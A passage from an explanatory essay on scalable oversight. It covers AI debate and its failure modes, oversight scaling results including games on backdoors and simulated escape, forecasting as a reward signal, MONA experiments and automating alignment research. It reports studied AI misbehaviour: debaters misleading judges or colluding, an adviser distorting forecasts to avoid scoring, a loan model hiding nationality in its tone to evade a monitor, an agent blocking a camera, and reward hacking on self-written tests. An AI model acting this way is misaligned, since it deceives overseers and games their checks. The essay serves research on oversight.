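Here Θ, which reflects how fast the atoms vibrate, is 400 kelvin, so T is 166 kelvin. Bob quotes the textbook's condition that λ must be much smaller than 1. The director can check the quotation, see that a λ of 1.0 doesn't meet it and rule for Bob. A formula suited to strong interactions would give roughly a seventh of 166 kelvin. The ruling falls a little short of Bowman's standard, because the director knows that the formula doesn't apply but not why.

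Each exchange roughly halves the disputed stretch, so a thousand steps would take about ten exchanges and a million about twenty. This narrowing could also save time. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a dispute about a large code change that narrows to which version of a library the company runs. A reviewer can check the version without reading the change.

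If Bob had chosen a sound step, Alice would have won and the director would have accepted the other nine steps unread. That is reasonable only if Bob could have found a fault anywhere in the derivation and the director can judge the final step.

### What the theory promises

Irving and colleagues compared debate with results in complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. They replaced the human with a fast program H that rules on statements. If an AI only presents an answer with supporting evidence, H can handle problems whose correct answers have short, checkable proofs, a class called NP. If two AIs can debate for many rounds, H can handle every problem in PSPACE, the class that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Alice wins on question q if

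there is an x₀ such that for every x₁ there is an x₂ such that … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1.

Alice chooses the statements x₀, x₂ and so on, and Bob chooses the ones in between. Suppose the question is how many primes there are below some enormous number. Alice states the total for the whole range and for its lower half. Bob says which half has a false total, Alice splits that half, and they continue until they disagree about a single number, which H can test.

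The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly with unlimited computing power, and Irving and colleagues present it only as an analogy. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras pointed out that the honest debater might have to simulate an exponential number of steps. They designed protocols in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number, even against a dishonest opponent who can simulate exponentially many. These protocols require the honest debater to write out a complete argument that a human could judge, which removes much of the benefit of examining only one branch.

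A later paper, *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026), objects to treating PSPACE as the range of problems people could supervise. A debate might certify a correct answer to a PSPACE problem, but the AI must first learn to produce correct answers, and the theorem doesn't show that training would teach it to do so.

Even accurate judging would be only part of a case that an AI is safe. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, consider an AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research with false results. The safety case needs four claims: that the AI has become good at debating, that this skill makes it mostly honest, that it stays honest once in use, and that its work can tolerate occasional errors. Experiments on judges' accuracy bear mainly on the second claim.

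### Flaws that nobody can locate

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tried debate with human debaters and judges on physics questions. They changed the rules to fix several forms of cheating, such as evasion and ambiguous wording. But a dishonest debater could still often build what they called an obfuscated argument, which has a fatal error that neither side can find.

Their simplest illustration uses a very large number, the product of two unknown primes. A quick test proves that the number has factors, but nobody knows how to find them in a reasonable time. The dishonest debater claims that the number has no factor below some value X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but not which. However often the debaters split the range, they are unlikely to reach the false part.

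The same trick works in ordinary language. A dishonest debater picks a supporting claim that sounds reasonable and has about an even chance of being true, uses it to defend the false answer, and repeats. The result is a long argument with errors in unknown places. If a thousand-step argument has one false step, checking 20 steps at random will find it 2% of the time. Bob can only reply that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest Bob would say the same about a sound argument. Barnes and Christiano could build such arguments for every physics question they studied.

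They also doubt that experts' knowledge always breaks down into steps that a layperson can judge. An expert may be rightly 90% sure of something because of concepts and instincts built up over years. An explicit argument that avoids those concepts may be far longer, and even the expert might not notice an error in it. The alloy example worked because the dispute depended on a condition in a textbook. If it had depended on a physicist's sense of which effects are small enough to ignore, the director could not have ruled on it.

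Brown-Cohen and colleagues' prover-estimator debate addresses the problem of hidden flaws. Alice, the prover, splits the claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, gives each part a probability of being true and no longer has to find the false one. Alice then picks a part and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues within that part. A human judges the last claim. Alice's reward depends on how wrong Bob's estimates were and whether she named the right direction.

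Suppose Alice's argument has ten parts, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob gives each part a 90% chance of being true. Whichever part Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only ten points and Alice gets little reward. She can gain from Bob's uncertainty only if she knows more than he does. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can, on average, keep a dishonest Alice to almost no reward using computing power not too far above hers.

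An honest Alice can also count on winning, but only with a stable argument, one that small doubts about its parts can't overturn. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most

ρ × ε.

A small ρ is good. In the paper's example, two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that most studies do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4, however many studies there are. In a chain where every step must hold, ρ equals the number of steps. If Bob gives each of ten steps a 90% chance of holding and the doubts are independent, the chance that all ten hold is 35%, so an honest Alice could lose while defending a sound derivation.

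Barnes made this objection in the discussion below *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), and added that the protocol doesn't solve the examples that first revealed the problem. A July 2026 revision of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem caused by the definition of stability. The new definition doesn't help long chains much. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show a saving over checking the whole argument when ρ is far smaller than the number of parts, but in a chain ρ equals that number.

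The reply therefore suits claims that rest on many separate studies, but it may lead an overseer to reject a sound theoretical derivation unless Alice can support it in another way, for example with a second method of calculation. Rejecting good work is safer than accepting bad work, though a laboratory would get little use from an overseer that rejected most correct theory. Brown-Cohen and Irving also ask whether a human judge can tell when pieces of evidence are independent. That can take expertise too, since three papers may rely on the same faulty instrument.

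These theories mostly assume that the human's final ruling is correct. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, drop that assumption for the simpler case where a person questions a single AI. Suppose each check lets a false claim through half the time. Five checks would then let it through only 3% of the time. But if the person wrongly rejects a true claim on one check in twenty, it survives all five only 77% of the time. Smaller checks help if they are easy enough to offset the errors added by having more of them. Zhang and colleagues also cite experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. Rulings on single steps varied so widely that the combined verdict was unreliable, which is worrying for a method that ends with a ruling on one step.

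### How well judges do

In the first large debate experiments, Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) asked judges questions about a story that only the debaters could read. Judges were more accurate with two opposing debaters than with one adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested mathematics, coding and logic, using AI judges weaker than the debaters, and found smaller gains. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) concludes from these results that part of the early success came from debaters quoting evidence the judge lacked. A judge who already has all the evidence, such as a chemist checking a complete derivation, needs a different kind of help.

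Elasky and colleagues therefore let the judge see everything. A stronger model answered a programming-contest problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for its answer. A critic then agreed or disagreed, and the judge, a weaker model, decided whether the answer was correct. For comparison, the same judge also heard the first model without a critic. The score gave equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers.

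The critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. Most of the gain came from judges rejecting wrong answers they would otherwise have accepted. In the three pairings where the critic helped, it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked its criticism. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less when it had the critic's comments, taking them on trust.

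This is more a hypothesis than a rule, since it rests on only five pairings, but it matters a lot for the expertise view. A highly capable AI will easily know more than the chemist, but it is much less certain that the chemist can check its criticism. The freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' study mostly could not.

Removing the later rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a single critique provided almost all the benefit. On these tasks, debate was therefore little more than a critique model, which people short of time would also want. Debate's narrowing procedure may matter more for long arguments, where one critique can't settle the question. Elasky and colleagues did not train models through debate, so their result doesn't show how useful it is in training, including as a defence against reward hacking, which *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) examines.

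Debate has helped human judges somewhat on scientific subjects. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) covers debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries that call for specialist knowledge. People were right 41% of the time before the debate and 58% after it, a real gain that still left them wrong about two times in five. Weaker AI judges did not improve. The paper also reports that the benefit carried over to related subtopics, where accuracy rose from 51% to 58%, but its own statistical test does not support this (p = 1.0).

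Style can also sway human judges. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, showed 369 people AI debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, they rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a known bias, for example by adding jargon, padding or fallacies. The rewriting moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points, whether or not it was defending the truth. The team kept only rewrites that changed at least one AI judge's verdict, so average rhetoric may have a smaller effect. But anyone can follow a detective story, and jargon may well sway judges more when they don't know the field.

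Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied what happens as the AI pulls further ahead of its overseer. They had language models play four games, each with one side as overseer and the other trying to defeat oversight. They rated the players on the Elo scale from chess, where a lead of 400 points gives the stronger side about ten wins for every loss. They then estimated the success of a chain in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which becomes the next overseer. For an AI 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, the success rates were:

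| Game | Oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate before a judge | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a party game about finding a hidden killer | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor in code | 10.0% |
| Simulated escape of an AI from a company | 9.4% |

The rates fall further as the gap widens. Debate's lead is smaller than it looks, because a judge choosing between two sides would be right half the time by chance. The trend is more encouraging, since more capable judges did better on three of the four sets of questions, and on the main set more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. Engels and colleagues assume that the debaters really oppose each other, but note that advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge.

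### Misleading a judge with true statements

All these experiments measure whether the judge's verdict is correct. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) argue in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debate can reach the right verdict through true statements and still mislead the judge about something else. Many arguments will win a given debate, so an AI with another aim can choose the ones that also serve it.

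For instance, Bob could win the alloy debate honestly but take all his examples from failed work on one family of metals. The director would correctly reject the derivation, but might then cancel a promising project on those metals, even though the debate was not about that project.

Holland and colleagues prove a version of this for one debate protocol. A debater shades each numerical estimate by too little to affect the verdict, but the shading conveys information about an unrelated matter, and the amount can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They propose having the opponent look for shading that persists over many rounds, which limits this method. The proof involves no human judges, so it shows that the opportunity exists but not how far people would be misled. Judges who lack expertise would presumably be the easiest to mislead, since noticing what someone has left out takes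 knowledge of the field.

### How much of the evidence comes from science

Very little of this evidence comes from science as scientists practise it. Bowman and colleagues used exam questions, Elasky and colleagues used contest problems and grid puzzles, and Liu and colleagues used detective stories. The specialist fields in the freelancers' study were law, surgery and Lojban. FindTheFlaws includes graduate-level science questions but no human score for them. Barnes and Christiano's physics problems and the debates about ten discoveries come closest, but even there the researchers knew the answers, and none of the judges had to decide whether to accept a new result.

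This is partly unavoidable, because researchers can't score a judge without knowing the truth. They could give judges the original papers behind results that specialists accepted and later overturned, mixed with papers whose results held up. They could also give non-specialists new results before specialists finish checking them, since AI systems now produce such results in mathematics and physics.

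Barnes also argues for experiments that test whether well-trained judges who engage deeply with each question can reach the right answer very reliably. Most existing studies test only whether a method beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin, which requires many participants and so favours short, cheap questions. Irving agrees that most experiments since the original work on obfuscated arguments have been too weak to detect the problem. A rise in accuracy from 41% to 58% is a significant improvement by the usual standard, but 58% is still too low for a laboratory to rely on when approving an alloy.

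## The view that feedback runs out first

A laboratory that doubts a judgement about the alloy can test a sample, but the board considering Brazil has no such test. People who think feedback runs out first want research to start with cases like the board's, because evaluators who never find out which of their judgements were wrong can learn little from them, however much time and help they get.

The arguments for this view come mainly from Christiano's essay on goals that are hard to measure and from *The spectrum* (2022), in which the research organisation Ought explains why it prefers to supervise an AI's reasoning rather than its results. Neither compares feedback with time and expertise, so the claim that feedback runs out first goes beyond both texts.

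### Goals that are hard to measure

Christiano lists pairs of goals that are easy to confuse. People can quickly measure progress towards the first in each pair but not the second:

| Easy to measure | Hard to measure |
|---|---|
| Persuading someone | Helping them find out what is true |
| Reducing someone's feeling of uncertainty | Increasing their knowledge |
| Raising reported life satisfaction | Helping people live good lives |
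| Reducing reported crime | Preventing crime |
| Increasing wealth on paper | Increasing real control over resources |

A police chief can try ten policies and keep the one that cuts reported crime the most, but that policy may do so by making crimes harder to report. Christiano thinks that to achieve the goals on the right, people need to understand what they are doing and why it should work. Data still help, but only if someone understands how a result should change the plan.

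The measurements may look fine throughout. In the discussion below the essay, Christiano imagines developers who train AI systems to act in ways that produce videos people rate as acceptable. Such systems would probably avoid killing anyone, but the videos would still look fine after things had gone badly wrong. The facts that revealed the problem would be too complicated for people to understand, so people would lack expertise as well as feedback. Carl Shulman replied that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to align later systems better and reverse most of the damage. That may be right, but people would have to distinguish fairly well-aligned AI from AI that only looks that way.

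Strategic advice belongs on the right of the table. The Brazilian sales figures will come late and reflect luck as well as the plan, and they can't show how the rejected plan would have done. By the time they are useful as feedback, the system that wrote the memo will probably have been replaced several times.

### How many decisions a fair test takes

Luck averages out over enough decisions. Suppose one adviser's plans succeed 55% of the time and another's 50%, a difference that any large company would pay for. If p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, the number of decisions needed from each adviser is about

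n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 limits the risk of seeing a difference between equally good advisers to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Distinguishing advisers with success rates of 55% and 50% takes about 1,560 decisions from each.

Very few organisations make that many. Suppose the manufacturer makes ten decisions a year on the scale of entering Brazil, which is generous, and gives five to each adviser:

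| Success rates | Decisions per adviser | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| 55% and 50% | 1,560 | 312 |
| 60% and 50% | 385 | 77 |
| 70% and 50% | 90 | 18 |
| 90% and 50% | 17 | 3 |

The company would also have to wait for the last results to come in. A ministry that made 50 such decisions a year would still need 62 years to detect the five-point difference. Only an adviser with a very large effect on outcomes would stand out within one director's career, and strategic advice may not have effects that large. *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals*, an essay in favour of building AI for strategic analysis, includes a guess that a 20% improvement in an organisation's big-picture strategy might raise its profits by only 0.5%.

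The developer is in a better position than any single client. If its system advises 1,000 companies, the developer could collect 1,560 decisions within months. It would still have to wait for the results, and by then it would no longer be selling that system. It would also need to assign advisers at random. Otherwise, if one adviser had more clients in Brazil, a fall in the Brazilian currency would make that adviser look worse than it is.

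### Forecasts as a training signal

Forecasting avoids some of these difficulties. A company can follow only one plan, but any number of forecasters can answer the same question and be scored against the outcome. Thousands of questions also resolve each year, many within weeks.

The usual measure is the Brier score. If a forecaster gives an event the probability q, the score is (q − 1)² if the event happens and q² if it doesn't, so lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. When the true chance of the event is p, the average score is

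p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first part is luck, which no forecaster can remove. The second is the penalty for reporting something other than the true chance. If that chance is 70%, an honest forecaster averages 0.21, while one who says 90% to sound decisive or 50% to be safe averages 0.25. A score is called proper if reporting the true chance gives the best average. *AlphaBet* (2026) proves that training an AI agent on a proper score has the same optimum as making its forecasts as good as possible, provided that no information about the outcomes leaks into what the agent can read.

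Waiting for outcomes would make training very slow, so developers can instead ask a model to predict events that happened after its training data end, whose outcomes they already know. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model this way in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*. They used other language models to generate 745,000 questions from about 248,000 news articles, such as who would be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025, and kept about 52,000 after filtering.

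Much of the filtering was meant to stop questions from giving away their answers. More than 40% of the questions that passed the first checks contained the answer in their text. When the researchers trained the model on questions with these leaks left in, it got worse at forecasting, perhaps because it learned to look for the answer in the text instead of reasoning about the event.

They also preferred open-ended questions, because a model can reason badly about a yes-or-no question and still be right half the time, and training then reinforces the bad reasoning. For open-ended questions, the model gives an answer and a probability q that it is correct. Its reward is 1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is correct and −q² if it isn't. If the model's best guess on a hard question has a 5% chance of being right, and it states that probability, its average reward is 0.0025. Answering "Unknown" with q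 = 0 gives a reward of zero, so the model gains almost nothing by guessing. A model trained this way answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time. When Chandak and colleagues added a full point for each correct answer, whatever its stated probability, the share fell to about 4%. This did not harm the model's calibration, which is how well its stated probabilities match how often it is right.

The finished model, with 8 billion parameters, had a better Brier score than a 120-billion-parameter model on 302 new questions about events from May to August 2025. Similarly, *Future-as-Label* (2026) reports that training on outcomes produced better forecasts than those of substantially larger models, on tests that included 293 questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus.

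In both cases, the developers decided what the model read. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) let their model search for its own evidence during training, so the reward also shaped how it searched. They used just over 2,100 resolved questions from the betting site Polymarket. The trained model finished ahead of four leading models, including Claude Opus 4.5, at about 5% of the running cost. Its lead over Opus was effectively a tie, at only 0.002 on a variant of the Brier score across 265 questions. Opus 4.5 was also no longer Anthropic's newest model, so the low cost is more impressive than the lead. The lead was widest on questions where Polymarket's bettors were undecided, which is where advice would be most useful.

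Training on outcomes can still reward luck. Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, warn that rewarding a model on a single outcome can teach it to rationalise that outcome. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) puts the gain from earlier outcome-based training at 5–10% of the Brier score, but adds that long training can push forecasts towards 0% or 100%. Such forecasts probably mean that the model has stopped searching and reasoning properly. Training on questions that are still open removes the risk of leaked answers. The agent in *FutureWorld* (2026) made forecasts, received its reward when the events resolved and improved over eight consecutive days of training. But this method requires waiting for results, so it suits questions that resolve in days better than ones that take years.

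Researchers can at least check whether a model's forecasts on distant questions are consistent with each other. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that the Brazilian venture will be profitable by 2030 and, asked separately, a 50% chance that it won't. Someone could sell a one-dollar bet on each outcome for $1.10 in total and pay out only a dollar. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) measures inconsistency as the profit a bettor could guarantee by trading against the forecasts in a simulated market whose prices move with each bet. A bettor could guarantee about one cent from the 60% and 50% forecasts, which is just enough for them to fail the check.

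Chandak and colleagues' training improved their model's consistency on questions about events as late as 2028, by 44% on this measure and 19% on another. They cite evidence that consistent models tend to forecast well. Checking consistency can't replace comparing forecasts with outcomes, though, because a model that gave every event and its opposite a 50% chance would score perfectly on this measure.

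### How good AI forecasters have become

Metaculus regularly compares AI forecasting systems, or bots, with ten professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie (p = 0.935). The bots had trailed by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. The choice of bots also mattered a great deal, since a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points.

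The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI with "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting. Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports much the same finding.

These results weaken the claim that nobody can train or test judgement about the future, but they are much less informative about the Brazilian memo. The examples in *FutureEval Spring Results* include how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026 and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before 15 March. All the questions in that round resolved between January and May. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that Metaculus's questions are short-term by definition, which limits what anyone can conclude from them. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer. Its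 remark that the professionals win by a large margin is out of date, but its point about short questions still holds. Whether forecasting skill carries over to other kinds of judgement is a separate empirical question.

### Why a good forecast can be bad advice

Even a perfect record on three-year questions would not make a forecaster a good adviser. Suppose 200 manufacturers have already entered Brazil. Half were financially strong, and 70% of those succeeded. The other half were weak, and 30% succeeded. A local partner made no difference to either group, but strong firms found partners more easily:

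| | Succeeded with a partner | Succeeded without one |
|---|---|---|
| Strong firms | 56 of 80 | 14 of 20 |
| Weak firms | 6 of 20 | 24 of 80 |
| All firms | 62 of 100 | 38 of 100 |

A forecaster who can't see the firms' finances should give a 62% chance of success to a firm with a partner and 38% to one without. These are good forecasts, with the best expected Brier score. But a board that read them as advice would look for a partner, expecting a 24-point improvement that doesn't exist.

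A forecaster who knew the finances would give 70% or 30% depending on them, with or without a partner, and would score better. More information helps, but nobody can tell from the score that an important cause is still missing. The surest remedy is to assign the choice at random, as in field trials of AI advice where the firms that receive it are chosen randomly.

Rewarding an adviser for its forecasts creates a worse problem once the forecasts influence the decision. Suppose plan A has a 60% chance of success and plan B has a 5% chance. If the adviser reports both honestly, the board chooses A, and the adviser's average Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. If the adviser instead gives A a 1% chance, the board chooses B, and the false forecast is never scored because nobody tries A. The adviser's honest forecast for B gets an average score of 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.05. Lower scores are better,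 so training would favour the adviser that misleads the board into choosing a plan that will almost certainly fail.

A proper score gives a system an incentive to forecast honestly only when the forecast will be scored. The board could restore the incentive by sometimes choosing between the plans at random and giving those cases extra weight in training, but few boards would decide at random whether to enter Brazil. It could also have one system recommend plans and a separate one forecast their results, without rewarding the forecaster for influencing the choice. The forecasts for rejected plans would still go unscored, but the forecaster would have less reason to distort them.

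### Asking a later evaluator

One proposal replaces the missing outcome with a later AI's rating. A participant in the discussion below *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals* suggests that a person or an AI write a strategy today, and that everyone agree that the most trusted AI evaluator in ten years' time will rate it on a numerical scale. Forecasting systems would predict that rating now. The rating could also wait until people have an AI they trust enough to give it.

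For the Brazilian memo, the board would ask for the predicted rating of each plan, including the ones it was going to reject. This has an advantage over waiting for sales figures, because a later evaluator can rate a plan that nobody carried out. The evaluator can also allow for luck, for example by recognising that a sensible plan failed because the currency collapsed.

The delay remains, however, because a forecasting system can't learn from ratings that won't exist until 2036. Developers could instead have today's best evaluator rate strategies from 2016 and train a forecaster to predict those ratings. But today's language models were trained on text about the decade since, so the forecaster would have to be a model trained only on older text, or the training would mostly reward remembering what happened.

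The proposal also relies on people identifying a trustworthy evaluator of strategy in ten years' time, which is the same problem they have now. If they choose an evaluator that prefers confident, well-written memos, the forecasters will learn to predict that preference and the board will get memos of that kind. The essay suggests less demanding variants, such as predicting what particular experts would conclude after long deliberation. The experts' ratings could arrive within a month, soon enough to use for training, but their quality would be limited by the experts' judgment.

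### Rewarding the reasoning

Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* explains that process supervision doesn't need an outcome, but needs a task that divides into parts people can understand. Ought points out that people already trust much work on this basis. For example, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work, although nobody had launched one before, because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying them.

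Ought applies the idea to an AI that advises on business decisions. With outcome-based training, the developer would reward it for trades, product launches and hires that proved profitable. With process supervision, it would learn to choose actions that look good in advance to a human supervisor who has examined them thoroughly with AI tools. For the Brazilian memo, a director might separately approve the demand estimate, the reading of import law, the assessment of the partner's motives and the way the memo combines them. If the director rejects the demand estimate, the system gets that feedback the same afternoon.

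Ought gave two reasons for preferring to supervise steps. Doing so works on tasks such as long-range forecasting and policy, where outcome data are expensive or impossible to get, and it gives the AI no outcome measure to game. Ought admitted that developers can almost always improve a system's score on a given measure by training the whole system on it, and that in vision and language such end-to-end systems had replaced more structured ones. A company whose competitor trains on profits might therefore find it hard to keep supervising steps.

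The early experiments were in mathematics. Uesato and colleagues compared rewards for steps with rewards for final answers on word problems in 2022, and Lightman and colleagues followed with harder problems in 2023. In the second study, a reward model trained on people's judgements of each step was much more reliable than one trained on final answers, according to OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*. OpenAI added that nobody knew how far this result would apply beyond mathematics. There are good reasons to doubt that it applies to strategy. A step in algebra is right or wrong, and the researchers could use the final answers to show which method worked better. Strategy has no such answer key to use when, for example, two experienced directors disagree about a partner's motives.

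### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Approving each step doesn't remove the incentive to game outcomes if later rewards still influence earlier steps. Suppose the system first proposes that the company judge the Brazilian venture by the number of distributors it signs up. The directors approve, since distributors matter. A year later the system recommends signing up anyone who will take the contract, and the number rises sharply. Each step looks defensible, and ordinary reinforcement learning would strengthen both, because the first step allowed the second to earn a high reward.

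Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, propose a way to break the link. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the system learns to choose the action that maximises

reward now + expected later rewards.

Under MONA, which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", it maximises

reward now + approval now,

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The system can still learn long plans, but only as far as the overseer can see the point of each step. Proposing the distributor count would earn the directors' approval and nothing more, so the system would have no reason to choose a measure because it will be easy to inflate.

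One experiment used invented loan applications. A language model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances with doubt, then approved or rejected the loan accordingly. The monitor did not detect this. The model trained with MONA did about as well as possible without using nationality.

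In another experiment, a model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training produced poor code and tests that were correct but trivially easy. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but higher on a separate set of good tests. A third experiment used a simple grid world with a camera that ended the task when it detected a box falling into a hole. An agent trained to look far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and then pushed both into the hole. The MONA agent pushed in one box, as intended.

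The researchers also added errors to the approval in the grid world. Even with large errors, they could find a planning horizon at which the agent did the task well without blocking the camera. This is encouraging for boards, whose approval will be far from perfect. But the added errors were random, whereas directors may all make the same mistake, such as overrating markets they have visited. An agent trained on their approval would learn to exploit it.

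Approval also must not depend on what happens after the action. When Farquhar and colleagues based it on the decisions of a frozen copy of the loan model, the tone trick came back, because the rewritten text could influence the copy too. They warn that a prediction market could cause the same problem. Traders might notice the nationality hidden in the text and correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer would approve without knowing why. Similarly, if a board used the AI forecasters described above and approved whichever step had the best forecast for the company's measured results, an accurate forecaster would rate the distributor trick highly.

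### Harmful means and a ceiling on quality

An adviser trained on results can find strategies that no director would have thought of, including some that no director would have allowed. If it is rewarded for three-year profits, it might devise an excellent distribution network or discover that bribing customs officials works, and training rewards both equally unless somebody notices the bribes. Training on approved steps gives the adviser no reason to learn schemes the directors can't follow, which rules out good schemes as well as bad ones.

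Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the drawback with the 37th move of a 2016 game in which the Go program AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol. Top players first thought the move was a blunder and understood only after the game that it was brilliant. An overseer approving each move would probably have rejected it. The example favours judging by outcomes because Go has a perfect measure of success. With a flawed measure, people often can't tell whether a move that baffles experts is brilliant or exploits the flaw.

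The directors only need to recognise a good step, and people can often judge plans they could not have produced. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues expect MONA to allow performance well above human level. They still don't recommend it for the systems of early 2025, whose failures developers could usually detect and patch.

MONA also doesn't prevent reward hacking within a single step. In one step, a model can write a memo that flatters the directors or leaves out an awkward fact, and their approval rewards it at once. Christiano's worry about persuasion applies here too. Process supervision therefore relies on the approver's judgement rather than creating the missing feedback, and nobody has measured how good that judgement is for strategy.

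Under Ought's compromise, the AI proposes actions that look good to people in advance, and a predictor of long-term results selects among those that look about equally good. The directors would rule out bribery, and the predictor could still select an unfamiliar distribution plan over a familiar one. A plan that no director understood would never reach the predictor. The arrangement would also limit the damage a misleading measure could do, although a trick the directors failed to recognise could still get through.

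A company could test whether its directors are fit for this role by giving them anonymised memos about old decisions at other firms and asking which plans succeeded, without telling them the results. If half the plans had succeeded, it would take about 195 memos to distinguish a board that is right 60% of the time from one that is guessing. At twelve pages each, that is 2,340 pages. Directors with decades in the trade would also recognise some of the firms.

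## The view that AI should first automate the research people can check

A fourth view is about alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Its supporters sort this research by how people find out whether it is right, whereas the earlier views sort work by field and by what its evaluators lack. They would have AI start with research that people can check with experiments or proofs, then help find better ways to evaluate the rest, some of which is as hard to judge as the Brazilian memo.

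Carlsmith recommends automating alignment research because human researchers are slow and scarce. If AI greatly speeds up the building of more capable AI while safety work still depends on people, safety researchers will probably run out of time. Carlsmith's goal is an AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Building one should be no harder than building a safe superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people), and it could then help build the superintelligence safely.

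### Three ways to evaluate research

Carlsmith divides research into three kinds:

| Kind | How people judge it | Example from other fields | Example from alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A number goes up | A score improves | A model predicts internet text more accurately | A model flatters users less often on a benchmark |
| Normal science | Experiments, predictions and mathematics | Biology, physics | Researchers train a model to write insecure code and find that it also misbehaves elsewhere |
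| Conceptual research | Thinking and arguing | Philosophy, predictions about the distant future | Someone argues that a new system is safe overall |

The classification depends on how people can evaluate the research, not on how much thought it takes. Relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics, so Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research. Research can also change category. The 2018 proposal for AI debate was conceptual when Irving and colleagues wrote it, but later models made it possible to test.

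Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating the first two kinds, because people have a good record of evaluating them. Biologists and physicists agree about much of what they have learned, while philosophers still disagree about most of their big questions. Alignment experiments have some advantages over biology, because researchers can look inside a model, change it and rerun the test at computer speed.

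### Using the checkable part to reach the rest

If a laboratory had a large number of AI researchers that could run experiments reliably, Carlsmith would use many of them to test ways of judging conceptual work on questions whose right answers the experimenters know or can find out. The researchers could withhold recent string theory results from an AI's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields could reproduce those results with the AI's help. They could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and test which kind of assistance helps those people notice. They could also ask forecasters what will happen in a simulated society and then run the simulation.

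The AI researchers could also study the system that produces the work. People who can't follow a string theory textbook may still trust it because respected professors wrote it and it was peer reviewed. The equivalent for an AI would be to look for signs of deception in its internal workings, or to test whether good work on easy tasks predicts good work on harder ones.

Carlsmith doesn't claim that this will be enough. A huge team of untrained crowd workers probably couldn't evaluate new string theory, even if someone split the task into tiny pieces, and physicists might be equally unable to evaluate superhuman string theory. Carlsmith also concedes that a safety case is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk, but is cautiously optimistic that people can do that without much AI help for the first automated researcher. Mistakes in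 a safety case would be more serious than in most research, because a developer can repeat a training run that bad research ruined but may not get a second attempt after relying on a bad safety case.

### Leike's case that this is within reach

In January 2026, Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, argued in *Alignment is not solved* that AI able to do research as well as a human researcher was close. Claude was already writing almost all of the team's research code and doing most of the transcript reading.

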